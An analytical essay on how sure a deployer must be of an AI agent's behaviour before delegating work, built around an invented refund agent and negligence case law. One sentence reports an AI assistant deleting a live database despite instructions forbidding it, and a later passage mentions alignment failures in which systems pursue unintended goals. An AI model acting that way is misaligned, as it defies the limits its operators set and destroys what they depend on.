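# How much predictive confidence a deployer needs before delegating tasks to AI agents

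## What a deployer has to predict before delegating

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, while an agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the policy covers it and sends the money back. Somebody may later have to undo what the agent did. Businesses now use agents to answer customers, write software and process payments. Before delegating such work, a deployer has to judge how the agent will behave. Courts, armies and engineers have long faced similar judgements, because employers, commanders and plant operators also rely on people and machines they do not fully control.

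### Agents, deployers and delegation

Definitions of an agent vary, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, lists the parts that most agents share: a language model that plans, written instructions, stored memory, and tools that let the model change something outside itself, such as a customer database. An agent works in a loop, in which it gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from fixed workflows and single prompts. Each decision depends on earlier observations, so the deployer cannot know the full sequence of actions in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word "agent" for the whole software system, of which the model is only one part.

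The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and decides what it may do. The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the term in nearly the same way, as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" outside personal, non-professional activity. The developer, who built the model, is usually someone else. The user is usually someone else too, if "user" means whoever makes the initial request, as it does in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. When a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund, the customer is the user and the shop is the deployer. Other firms may supply the platform, the tools or the finished agent, and IMDA warns that a deployer may find a bought-in agent hard to observe and control. Under UK consumer law, at least, a business is responsible for what its agent does as it is for what an employee does, even if another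 company designed or supplied the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

A deployer delegates a task when it stops checking every output. A CMA policy paper, quoted by the law firm Ashurst, describes consumers as moving from "using tools to delegating outcomes", and the phrase fits businesses too. If a clerk reads each proposed refund before the money moves, the clerk can catch a wrong one, and the agent's mistake wastes only a little of the clerk's time. Without the clerk, nobody checks until a customer complains or the accounts fail to balance. The deployer therefore has to predict, before the first request arrives, what the agent will do across thousands of requests that nobody will look at.

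IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action; person and agent work together, with approval at significant steps; the agent works alone except at critical steps or failures; or the agent works alone and people at most audit it afterwards. The deployer needs to predict more at each successive level. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the two ends of this range augmentation and automation, and suggests that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the output. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. That seems right, but people who approve an agent's actions all day tend to trust it too much, which IMDA discusses as automation bias. A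 deployer that relies on human review therefore also has to predict how reliably the reviewers will catch the agent's mistakes.

### A retailer and its refunds

Take an invented retailer, with invented figures, that is considering an agent for its refund requests.

| Fact (invented) | Figure |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | 20,000 a month |
| Test cases the agent has handled | 400 |
| Wrong refunds in those tests | 4, costing $80 each on average |
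| Disclosures of another customer's data in those tests | none |
| Cost of one such disclosure, if it happened | about $50,000 |
| Refunds that the retailer's clerks get wrong | 2 per cent |
| Cost of a human check | $1 a request |

The clerks give the retailer an error rate to compare with the agent's, and they would do the work if the retailer withdrew the agent.

Real agents show a similar pattern of common minor failures and rare serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through simulated airline customer service, in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings, and had a language model judge the transcripts against four rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers point out that a single unauthorised exposure of data can do serious harm.

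### What "99 per cent reliable" leaves out

Suppose a vendor tells the retailer that its agent is "99 per cent reliable". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites an international standard that defines reliability as performing as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The vendor hasn't specified the requirement or the conditions, so nobody could yet say what would make the claim false.

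The first omission is the agent's configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools and any memory it keeps. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, ties any claim about an agent's failures to one frozen configuration and an expiry date, and withdraws the claim when the configuration changes. Even a change in a prompt's wording can matter, because an agent's behaviour depends a good deal on its instructions. *DelegationBench* (2026) examines when agents act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse, using ten models and 48 matched pairs of scenarios. When the instructions stated the rules explicitly, the models followed them almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy (a score that weights each type of case equally) between 97.3 and 100 per cent. They did worse when the delegation was ambiguous, which *DelegationBench* regards as the common case in practice.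 The retailer's tests of its agent therefore partly measure how clear its own refund policy is. If it rewrites the policy loosely, or gives the agent a tool that can search all customer accounts, the 400 old test cases no longer describe the agent it is using.

The deployer also has to predict what kinds of failure will occur. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a plain success rate, that deletion and a badly formatted answer each count as one failure. The retailer needs at least two claims, one about wrong refunds and one about disclosures, and has to decide which failures each covers. In its example of a refund agent, the CMA mentions the customer's statutory rights over faulty goods, separate rights for a customer who changes their mind, and any longer returns period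 the shop has promised. An agent that refuses money the customer is owed has also failed, but a retailer looking only for overpayments would not count that failure.

Once the retailer has defined the kind of failure, it can use a failure rate to describe how often the agent fails in that way. The rate can be the share of tasks that fail, which suits refunds, or the number of failures per hour of operation, which suits an agent that runs continuously, such as one that monitors a machine.

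An agent's failure rate also depends on the mix of cases, meaning the kinds of task and circumstance it meets in use and how often. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that agents with different patterns of success can have the same average score, and that the average shifts with the choice of tasks. In deVadoss's simulation of 500 deployments, overstating the share of easy cases raised a deployer's average chance of passing an audit from 2.3 to 48 per cent, with no change to the agent. In another simulation, the agent failed on 2 per cent of ordinary cases and 15 per cent of cases from a small group that made up 1 per cent of the traffic. The permitted rate was 5 per cent. An audit of 400 cases passed the agent 85 per cent of the time, because so few cases from the small group turned up. Both simulations used inputs deVadoss chose and no real agent, so they show that an honest-looking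 average can hide these problems, but not how often it does.

A figure of "99 per cent" might be the share of test cases that went well or a prediction about future cases. Getting from the first to the second takes a statistical argument, which comes with a confidence level. The confidence level is how often the testing method would give a correct bound on the failure rate if someone repeated the test many times. NIST, the US standards institute, published a report in 2026 that takes a similar step for benchmarks, using the results of 22 models to estimate what it calls generalized accuracy and the uncertainty in that estimate.

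A complete claim for the retailer might therefore be that this model version, with this refund policy and these account permissions, will pay out a wrong amount on no more than 2 per cent of requests drawn from the shop's ordinary monthly traffic, and that the method used to set that ceiling gives correct ceilings 95 times in 100. The test record may not support this claim, but the retailer and the vendor would be arguing about the same thing. Predictive confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a stated claim about how an agent will behave in a stated use. It is broader than the confidence level, because even a statistically perfect test supports the claim very little if it used the wrong mix of cases or last month's configuration.

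### Rare failures, foreseeable failures and good evidence

People who call an agent "predictable" may mean that it seldom fails, that they know where it will fail, or that they have good reason to believe either of these. One of these can easily be true without the others.

A deployer can prevent an agent's failures more easily if it can predict which tasks the agent will get wrong, even when the agent fails often. For example, a retailer's agent might mishandle every refund on an order paid partly by gift card, which is one order in twenty, and get everything else right. The retailer can check the payment method before the agent starts and send those orders to a clerk, which prevents almost all the failures. Another agent might err only once in a thousand requests, a failure rate fifty times lower, but on orders of every sort and with nothing in the request to give warning. The retailer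 could then catch the errors only by checking everything.

Sorting work this way is already common. Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, lets an agent reset passwords unaided, requires an engineer to approve repairs to failed connections between systems, and doesn't let the agent handle security changes. Dayos sorts tasks by how bad and how reversible a mistake would be, while the gift-card rule sorts them by where mistakes occur, but both depend on recognising the type of task before the agent starts it.

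An accuracy score does not show which of the two imagined patterns an agent follows. As the researchers from Princeton University told NIST, one agent may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, while another with the same score fails on different tasks in every run. To measure this difference, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored the agent's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeded on that task, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was at best modest in all 15 models, the newest of them from mid-2026, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The study covers only two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, so a deployer's own agent is likely to differ. Even if an agent fails on the same 30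 test cases every time, people may be unable to say what those cases have in common, and then the retailer does not know which live requests to hold back.

How much a deployer needs to foresee individual failures seems to depend on how large the failures are and who suffers them. Rabanser and colleagues take from safety engineering the principle that failing in expected ways is preferable to failing rarely but unpredictably, which is too strong as a general rule. A shop that knows roughly how many small wrong refunds to expect can budget for them, as it does for theft, without foreseeing any particular one, because it handles many refunds, each loss is small, and the shop bears most of it. Scattered disclosures of private data are much harder to accept as a routine part of business, since the harm falls partly on customers who never agreed to the risk.

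How reliable an agent is and how strong the evidence of its reliability is are separate questions. Even if an agent errs only once in a thousand requests, a retailer that has watched it handle ten has almost no basis for concluding that. Strong evidence can also show that an agent is bad. To conclude that failures are limited to gift-card orders, the retailer needs tests on all the other orders, because failed gift-card refunds show only that gift cards are one source of trouble. Asking the agent how sure it is helps only if its stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration) and is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong (discrimination).

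The retailer's record on data disclosures shows how the three can be confused. The retailer easily foresaw that the agent might disclose data, and the tests showed no disclosures. Neither fact establishes how often the agent would disclose data over months of live requests, or whether 400 cases are enough to estimate that rate.

### Three questions for any standard

Anyone who judges the retailer's decision, beforehand or in court afterwards, has to answer three questions: which harms the retailer must anticipate, how likely those harms can be before it must not delegate, and how much evidence it must have for its beliefs about them. Different answers have been worked out in negligence law for drivers and doctors, in the law of command responsibility for soldiers, and in engineering codes for aircraft and chemical plants.

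## Foreseeable harm in negligence law

Negligence is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. If the retailer's agent disclosed a customer's data and the customer sued in negligence, much of the argument would be about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the retailer's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

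### The elements of a claim

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) sets out the five elements of a negligence claim in American state courts. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a reasonable person in the circumstances. The breach must have been a factual cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning that the link between the two is close enough to make liability fair. The claimant must also have suffered an injury. English courts use similar elements, though they usually discuss proximate cause as remoteness.

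Foreseeability bears on duty, breach and proximate cause. In the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, while a jury usually decides the other two. A judge who finds no duty because the harm was unforeseeable can therefore end the case before a jury hears it.

The best-known dispute about duty is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), from the Court of Appeals of New York. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a small package, wrapped in newspaper, out of his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and the shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. Chief Judge Cardozo ruled against her, holding that the railway owed a duty only to people whom a watchful person would have seen to be in danger, and that nothing about the package suggested danger to someone so far away. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought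 that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to create unreasonable dangers, and that proximate cause should limit how far liability extends. The retailer's customers are obviously people its agent could harm. Someone who lives with a customer, and is harmed because the agent gave out their shared address, might have more trouble establishing a duty under Cardozo's approach.

American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine if a defendant owed a duty of care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, removes foreseeability from the duty stage, as courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have done, but most states keep it there. Abungu cites a 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts consider the particular claimant's injury or risk when deciding duty, and that only a handful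 consistently consider the general range of harm.

### How likely the harm has to be

A defendant doesn't breach the duty of care merely by failing to prevent something foreseeable. In August 1947 a cricket ball cleared a fence whose top stood about 17 feet above the pitch and hit Bessie Stone outside her house, nearly 100 yards from the batsman. The club knew that balls occasionally left the ground, and the evidence showed about six in 38 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords decided for the club. Lord Porter accepted that the club could foresee a ball reaching the road and conceivably hitting someone, but required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate" an injury. He pointed out that if a bare possibility were enough, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. The English High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020, according to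 Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021).

The retailer would struggle to compare itself with the cricket club, because a small chance of harm per request becomes a regular event over thousands of requests. An agent that disclosed data once in 10,000 requests would do so about twice a month at the retailer's volume. To match the club's record of roughly one escaped ball every six years, it would have to fail only about once in 1.5 million requests. Even at that rate, the agent would cause harm more often than the club did, because every disclosure exposes someone's data, while most escaped balls hit nobody. The agent also made wrong refunds in 1 per cent of its tests, which suggests about 200 a month, so the retailer could hardly call them unforeseeable.

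Besides likelihood, American juries consider how severe the foreseeable harm is and what precautions were available. The Hand formula expresses this comparison as an inequality. Juries judge the risk as it stood when the defendant acted. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. By the same reasoning, two retailers that deploy the same agent on the same evidence are equally careful or careless, even if only one ever has a disclosure.

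### Kinds of damage

Once a claimant has proved that a defendant was careless, a court still has to decide which consequences of that carelessness the defendant must pay for. In the *Polemis* case of 1921, workers unloading a ship let a board fall into the hold. It struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, but the English Court of Appeal held the defendants liable for all the direct results of their carelessness.

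Forty years later, the Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales usually known as *The Wagon Mound*. A shipping company's employees had spilled furnace oil into a bay, where it caught fire and damaged a dock. The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also congealed on the dock's slipways, but the Privy Council decided that this minor damage did not make the company liable for the fire. Viscount Simonds held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". On this test, a retailer that should have foreseen wrong refunds is not automatically liable in negligence for every other kind of harm its agent causes.

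### What counts as the same kind of accident

Any accident can be classified as many different kinds, so the same accident can look foreseeable when described broadly but like a freak event when described in detail. Two British cases from 1963 show how much can depend on which description a court chooses.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords allowed a boy's claim for burns, although experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion that caused them. Post Office workmen had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went inside. As they came out, the younger one knocked a lamp into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he fell in and was badly burned. The Scottish courts had rejected his claim because the explosion was unforeseeable. But it was obvious that a boy playing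 with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, and Lord Guest thought that an explosion was "only one way in which burning can be caused". Lord Reid thought it was no defence that the lamp, a known source of danger, had behaved unpredictably.

Nine months later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone in a factory knocked a loose asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including a worker who had come in to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that intense heat made the cover produce water, which turned to steam. The worker argued that the factory should have foreseen burns from a splash, and that an eruption was only a bigger splash. He lost because the judges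 regarded a splash and an eruption as different kinds of accident.

The description "burns from hot liquid" would have covered both the splash and the eruption, just as "burning" had covered the lamp accident. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, called the Edinburgh explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable" and thought it "quite unrealistic" to say the same of the eruption. What people knew beforehand probably explains the difference better. Everybody knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but nobody suspected that the cover could cause an eruption.

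### The refund agent's disclosure, described two ways

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent for a refund. The agent searches for the order number and finds two orders, because the shop reused old numbers when it changed its software. It opens the wrong one. As a precaution, it then copies another customer's name, address and purchases into a message and asks the first customer to confirm them.

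The claimant would say that an agent with access to customer accounts showed one customer's data to another. The retailer had tested for exactly that and estimated what it would cost, so on this description the harm was foreseeable. The retailer would say that the agent relied on a duplicated order number left over from a change of software, then quoted the wrong record while trying to check it, which nobody had thought of. If the court adopts the retailer's description, the claim fails, even though the agent, the tests and the injury are the same. Payments raise the same problem. Any shop can foresee an agent sending money to the wrong person, but almost none could predict the steps that would lead to it.

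Claimants can't choose the broadest description available. If "the agent made a mistake" were specific enough, every harm an agent caused would be foreseeable, and the limit the Privy Council set in *The Wagon Mound* would disappear.

After *Hughes*, an English court would probably reject the retailer's argument if it rested only on the unusual way the disclosure happened. Even Cardozo accepted in *Palsgraf* that a defendant need not have had notice of "the particular method in which an accident would occur". The argument is somewhat stronger in the United States, where Abungu reports that claims can fail at proximate cause when an unexpected chain of events caused the harm. The retailer would have a stronger argument if a violent former partner used the disclosed address to find and attack the customer. An assault is arguably a different kind of damage from a loss of privacy, and the court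 would have to decide whether a shop should have foreseen it.

The customer would also have to prove breach and a recoverable injury. Negligence law generally protects people's bodies and property more readily than their finances, so a claim over a disclosure that caused only expense might fail even if the expense was foreseeable.

### Whether agents are too unpredictable for negligence

Some legal scholars think AI creates a deeper problem than the choice of description. Yavar Bathaee, whose argument Abungu summarises, points out that AI models find patterns and solutions that no person would have thought of. He asks how a court could expect an ordinary reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if its builders cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add two practical difficulties. A claimant who can't reconstruct how the system reached its decision may be unable to prove fault,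 and if nobody can forecast how a system might cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would have been enough.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies this worry to the users of agents. Neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict the agent's acts. The agent has no legal personality, so perhaps nobody is responsible, a problem the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. However, Krook is writing about criminal law, where guilt often depends on what a person intended or knew. The gap should be narrower in negligence, where it is enough that the defendant ought to have foreseen the harm. Krook's remedy also does not require predicting particular acts, since it would make users strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge.

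Bathaee's question matters only if the defendant must foresee how the agent will reach the harmful result, and the Post Office lost in *Hughes* although nobody could have foreseen the explosion. Benhamou and Ferland's point about precautions is harder to answer, because even when the kind of harm is obvious, a claimant has to show what a careful deployer would have done differently. Claimants will often be able to show this. The retailer, for example, could have let the agent open only the account of the customer making the request, which would have prevented the disclosure whatever the agent's reasoning.

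In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) takes the opposite view, that tort law is already flexible enough. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. She sees little difficulty with the first two. Experts often warn about alignment failures in general but can rarely predict what the next one will look like, so whether it counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly the harm is described. The Restatement leaves that choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. Lior wants courts to describe the harm broadly, because otherwise AI companies and users could escape liability by pointing to the alignment problem. Maarten Herbosch, another scholar whom Abungu discusses, likewise considers it enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

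This view fits the older cases better, at least where the harm is familiar, but it is partly a recommendation. Lior concedes that it is unclear how courts will treat foreseeability in misalignment cases, and juries have discretion to describe a harm broadly or narrowly. Some of her own examples, such as the claim that AI will foreseeably cause catastrophic risks, are so broad that almost any harm would count as foreseeable.

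### Abungu's case against the developer

Abungu also wants broad descriptions, but he thinks others who favour them have not fully explained why an agent's unpredictability should help the claimant. He argues that it should because developers chose that unpredictability. He borrows the idea of an "abstraction choice" from Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and leave out everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, doesn't consider where the water and beans come from.

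Abungu argues that AI developers make a similar choice when they build on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. They gain accuracy but accept that they cannot explain how the model reaches its outputs. They could instead use decision trees or rule-based systems, which people can inspect. Developers also choose autonomy when they use reinforcement learning. They specify a reward and let the model learn how to earn it, so they cannot predict how it will handle every situation. Abungu concludes that it would be unfair to let developers avoid liability because of unpredictability they accepted for the sake of performance.

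Abungu considers three objections. The first is that opacity is intrinsic to such complex systems. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers chose to build systems that complex, and more thoughtful choices could reduce the opacity. The second is that companies spend heavily on making their models interpretable. He replies that they are repairing a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. He replies that this does not settle the matter, because courts have often found that an industry's customs fell below the standard of care.

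Abungu's answer to the first objection seems the weakest. A simple decision tree could not read free-form complaints and work through a company's software, so for most uses the choice was between an opaque agent and no agent. He comes close to admitting this when he describes the risks of abstraction as inseparable from its benefits. A company can still fairly bear responsibility for choosing to sell an unpredictable product, but that reasoning would support strict liability at least as well as a change to foreseeability.

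His proposal has three parts. Courts should keep existing law where it already favours claimants, replace detailed inquiries at the duty stage with a general category of harm, and leave the detailed inquiries to juries at the breach and proximate cause stages. What this would change depends on the state:

| How courts treat foreseeability at the duty stage | Example | Abungu's reform |
|---|---|---|
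| They in effect presume it | Oregon | None |
| They presume it, but policy reasons can defeat the duty | Iowa, Nebraska | Accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
| They examine the facts of each case | New York | Treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |

Abungu illustrates this with a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer, which argues that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error. In a state like New York, a judge might accept this argument and dismiss the case. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go ahead, and the developer could still argue to the jury that it designed and tested the agent carefully.

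The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty, partly because people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that his reform only moves the question of foreseeability to later stages, and that compensating victims matters as well as preventing harm. The reform covers only personal injury claims against developers under US law, and only when the agent carries out several steps with little or no human oversight. It would not cover the refund agent's disclosures unless they physically or mentally harmed someone.

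### A deployer who did not design the agent

The hospital in Abungu's example is a deployer, but he analyses only the developer's duty. His reform would probably make little difference to the hospital. Hospitals already owe their patients a duty of care, so a judge is unlikely to dismiss a patient's claim for lack of one.

The argument about choices is harder to apply to the retailer, which did not choose the transformer or the training method and usually could not have examined either. Its position looks more like that of the factory in *Doughty*, which bought the cover from the bath's reputable manufacturers for its intended purpose. The court accepted that the factory was not to blame for failing to know what the makers and the whole trade did not know. A deployer whose agent fails because of a hidden property of the model could make a similar argument.

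That defence has limits. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years before the accident, while a deployer may be using a model that is a few months old. The defence also weakens as knowledge spreads. Once the experiments had explained the eruption, no factory could have claimed that another one was unforeseeable. Agents have already disclosed data and deleted databases, so the risk of giving one access to customer accounts is closer to the known danger of the paraffin lamp than to the unknown danger of the cover.

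The deployer also makes choices. The retailer decided to use an agent instead of clerks, to let it search every account, and to stop checking its messages. These choices made an unpredictable model dangerous to particular customers, and the retailer could have chosen differently without knowing anything about transformers. A narrower version of Abungu's argument therefore applies to deployers, who should not be able to use an agent's unpredictability as a defense when they chose the access that made it harmful. Abungu allows for something like this when he suggests that juries could consider whether the deployer used the model appropriately, or had fine-tuned it so much that the developer should no longer be liable.

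If a court adopts the broad description and holds that the retailer should have foreseen a disclosure, the retailer has to count disclosures among the risks of using the agent. But so does every other shop that lets an agent open customer accounts, whether it tested the agent on ten requests or ten million. Foreseeability on that description therefore can't distinguish careful shops from careless ones. Lord Porter's "sufficient probability" in *Bolton v Stone* comes closer to a threshold, but he put no number on it, and the club had decades of experience to judge the risk by. The retailer has to consider every foreseeable harm, but how sure it must be that those harms will seldom happen depends on what reasonable care requires.

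## Reasonable care in choosing and supervising an agent

Negligence law holds a deployer to the standard of a reasonable person in its position. A retailer that did its honest best can therefore still lose a negligence claim if an ordinarily careful retailer with the same information and resources would have done more.

Courts compare professionals with competent members of their own profession. In England, under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what the doctor did. American courts also give professional custom a lot of weight, but they don't always treat it as decisive. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young.

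According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), a doctor who relies on an AI agent still owes patients the same standard of care. The retailer claims no professional skill, so a court would compare it with other reasonable retailers.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor along with five other barges. A tanker's propeller made a hole in it and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of it had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

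Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if she does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no numbers into this formula. He mentioned the short January days and the wartime traffic, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless that person had an excuse for being absent. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Lawyers and economists have since applied the formula much more widely, though American judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, without using the formula. The formula also provides no way to estimate *P*, which is a deployer's main difficulty.

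### The retailer's sums

A human check costs the retailer $1, so checking all 20,000 monthly requests would cost $20,000. The agent made wrong refunds in 1 per cent of its tests. At that rate it would make 200 wrong refunds a month, costing $80 each, or $16,000. The checks would cost more than the errors, so the formula does not require them.

If the agent also discloses a customer's data once in 20,000 requests, that adds one disclosure a month, at a cost of $50,000, and reverses the answer.

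| What the agent gets wrong | Expected loss a month | Cost of checking everything | Does the formula require checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds only | $16,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Wrong refunds, and one disclosure in 250,000 requests | $20,000 | $20,000 | Break-even |
| Wrong refunds, and one disclosure in 20,000 requests | $66,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

These sums assume that a check catches every error. If the clerks caught only three quarters of the wrong refunds, checking would save $12,000 and be even less worthwhile. In the last row, though, the checks would pay for themselves even if they prevented only a third of the losses.

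The answer changes at about one disclosure a year, and the retailer can't tell from 400 tests without a disclosure whether to expect more or fewer than that.

Who bears the losses also matters. Overpaid refunds are mostly the retailer's own money, so a customer suing over a disclosure could not easily complain about them. If a court counted only disclosures, the break-even rate would be one in 50,000 requests, assuming the full $50,000 is harm to the customer. Some of it might instead be the retailer's own legal bills.

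The formula also has to be applied to one precaution at a time. Suppose the retailer could prevent nearly all disclosures by paying $1,000 a month to limit the agent to the account of the customer making the request. At one disclosure a month, the restriction would save about $50,000. With it in place, checking every request would again cost $20,000 to prevent $16,000 of wrong refunds. A retailer that did neither would therefore be negligent for failing to restrict access, but not necessarily for failing to check every request.

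### Choosing an agent and keeping it

The law on hiring people is the closest parallel to delegating tasks to AI. Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the New Mexico Supreme Court (2010) cites in its notes to a jury instruction, makes a principal liable for harm caused by its "negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". In the Restatement, an agent is a person or company and a computer program is a tool, so the section applies to AI only by analogy, though the activities it lists describe a deployer's work fairly well.

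Under a North Carolina decision quoted by the UNC School of Government, an employer is liable for negligent hiring only if it knew or should have known that the employee was unfit. How thoroughly an employer has to check depends on the work.

The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024) concerned a crash during the sugar beet harvest. Alberto Lopez, hauling beets at the end of a night shift, crossed the centre line of a highway and seriously injured another driver. He had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired. His employer, Braaten Farms, had glanced at his licence from a foot away and made no other checks. Menholt Farms had hired Braaten Farms as a contractor for years and had never asked how it chose its drivers.

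The court recognised a claim for negligently selecting a contractor, as most states do, and followed an older Restatement on how much the hirer must find out. The hirer can assume, unless it knows otherwise, that a contractor with a good reputation is competent to do simple work with little physical danger. It may have to go to "considerable pains to investigate" if the work is highly dangerous and needs special skill. The judges divided evenly on whether the case against Menholt Farms should have gone to a jury, so the lower courts' rulings for the farm stood.

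A hirer can assume an agent is competent based on its reputation, but an AI agent whose vendor changed the model last month has almost no reputation in its present form. Even for seemingly simple work like refunds, a careful retailer would therefore, before deployment, at least find out how the agent applies the shop's refund policy and which accounts it can open. For an agent that sets drug doses, the deployer would need to investigate much more.

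The lower courts disagreed about whether Menholt Farms had to examine its contractor's hiring. The trial judge thought this was "one step too far removed". One appeal judge thought a jury could decide otherwise, because driving a large truck is dangerous work. A retailer is in much the same position as Menholt Farms if it investigates its vendor but never asks which model the vendor uses or whether the vendor can replace that model without notice.

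The claim covers only physical harm, so a customer whose data leaked would need a different claim, though the court's reasoning about investigation might still help. The harm must also come from the quality that made the choice careless. For example, if the retailer should have noticed that its agent was bad at arithmetic, that does not make it liable under this rule when the agent sends someone's address to a stranger.

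A deployer who chooses an agent carefully can still supervise it carelessly. For example, keeping the agent may be careless if complaints about wrong refunds pile up and nobody reads them. The deployer therefore has to arrange in advance how it will learn about failures. Herbosch adds that deployers who don't monitor an agent's outputs may find it hard to prove in court that they were careful.

### Entrusting accounts and tools

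Someone who hands a dangerous thing to an unfit person can be liable for negligent entrustment. The usual examples involve cars. *Vince v. Wilson*, a Vermont case, cites a Maryland father who was liable because he had paid for his son's car, knowing that the son was an irresponsible driver. The Arkansas Supreme Court (1992) requires proof that the supplier "knew or had reason to know" of the other person's failings.

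"Reason to know" is a narrower standard than "should know". A person has reason to know something if a reasonable person would infer it from information already in hand, and should know it if reasonable care would have led them to discover it. The Colorado Bar Association sets out two Restatement rules that differ on this point. Section 390, on supplying things to others, uses "reason to know", while section 308, on letting others use things under one's control, uses "should know".

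A retailer that ignored reports of its agent opening the wrong accounts would fail both tests. A retailer that had never tested the agent might pass the first but fail the second. The retailer keeps control of its customer database while the agent uses it, so section 308 seems the better analogy, and that section would require the retailer to look for problems. Entrustment can also apply to agents directly, for example when a business gives a powerful agent to an employee it knows will approve every action without reading it.

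### Following common practice

A retailer that supervises its agents as closely as other shops do may still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper*, 15 years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand (1932) rejected a similar defence based on common practice. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The radios on board belonged to the tugs' masters and weren't working, so the masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Four other tows had put in at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a forecast. Only one tug line regularly supplied its boats with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

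Common practice is useful evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't a complete defence. Before delegating, the retailer has to find out which safeguards exist and what they cost, as well as what its competitors do.

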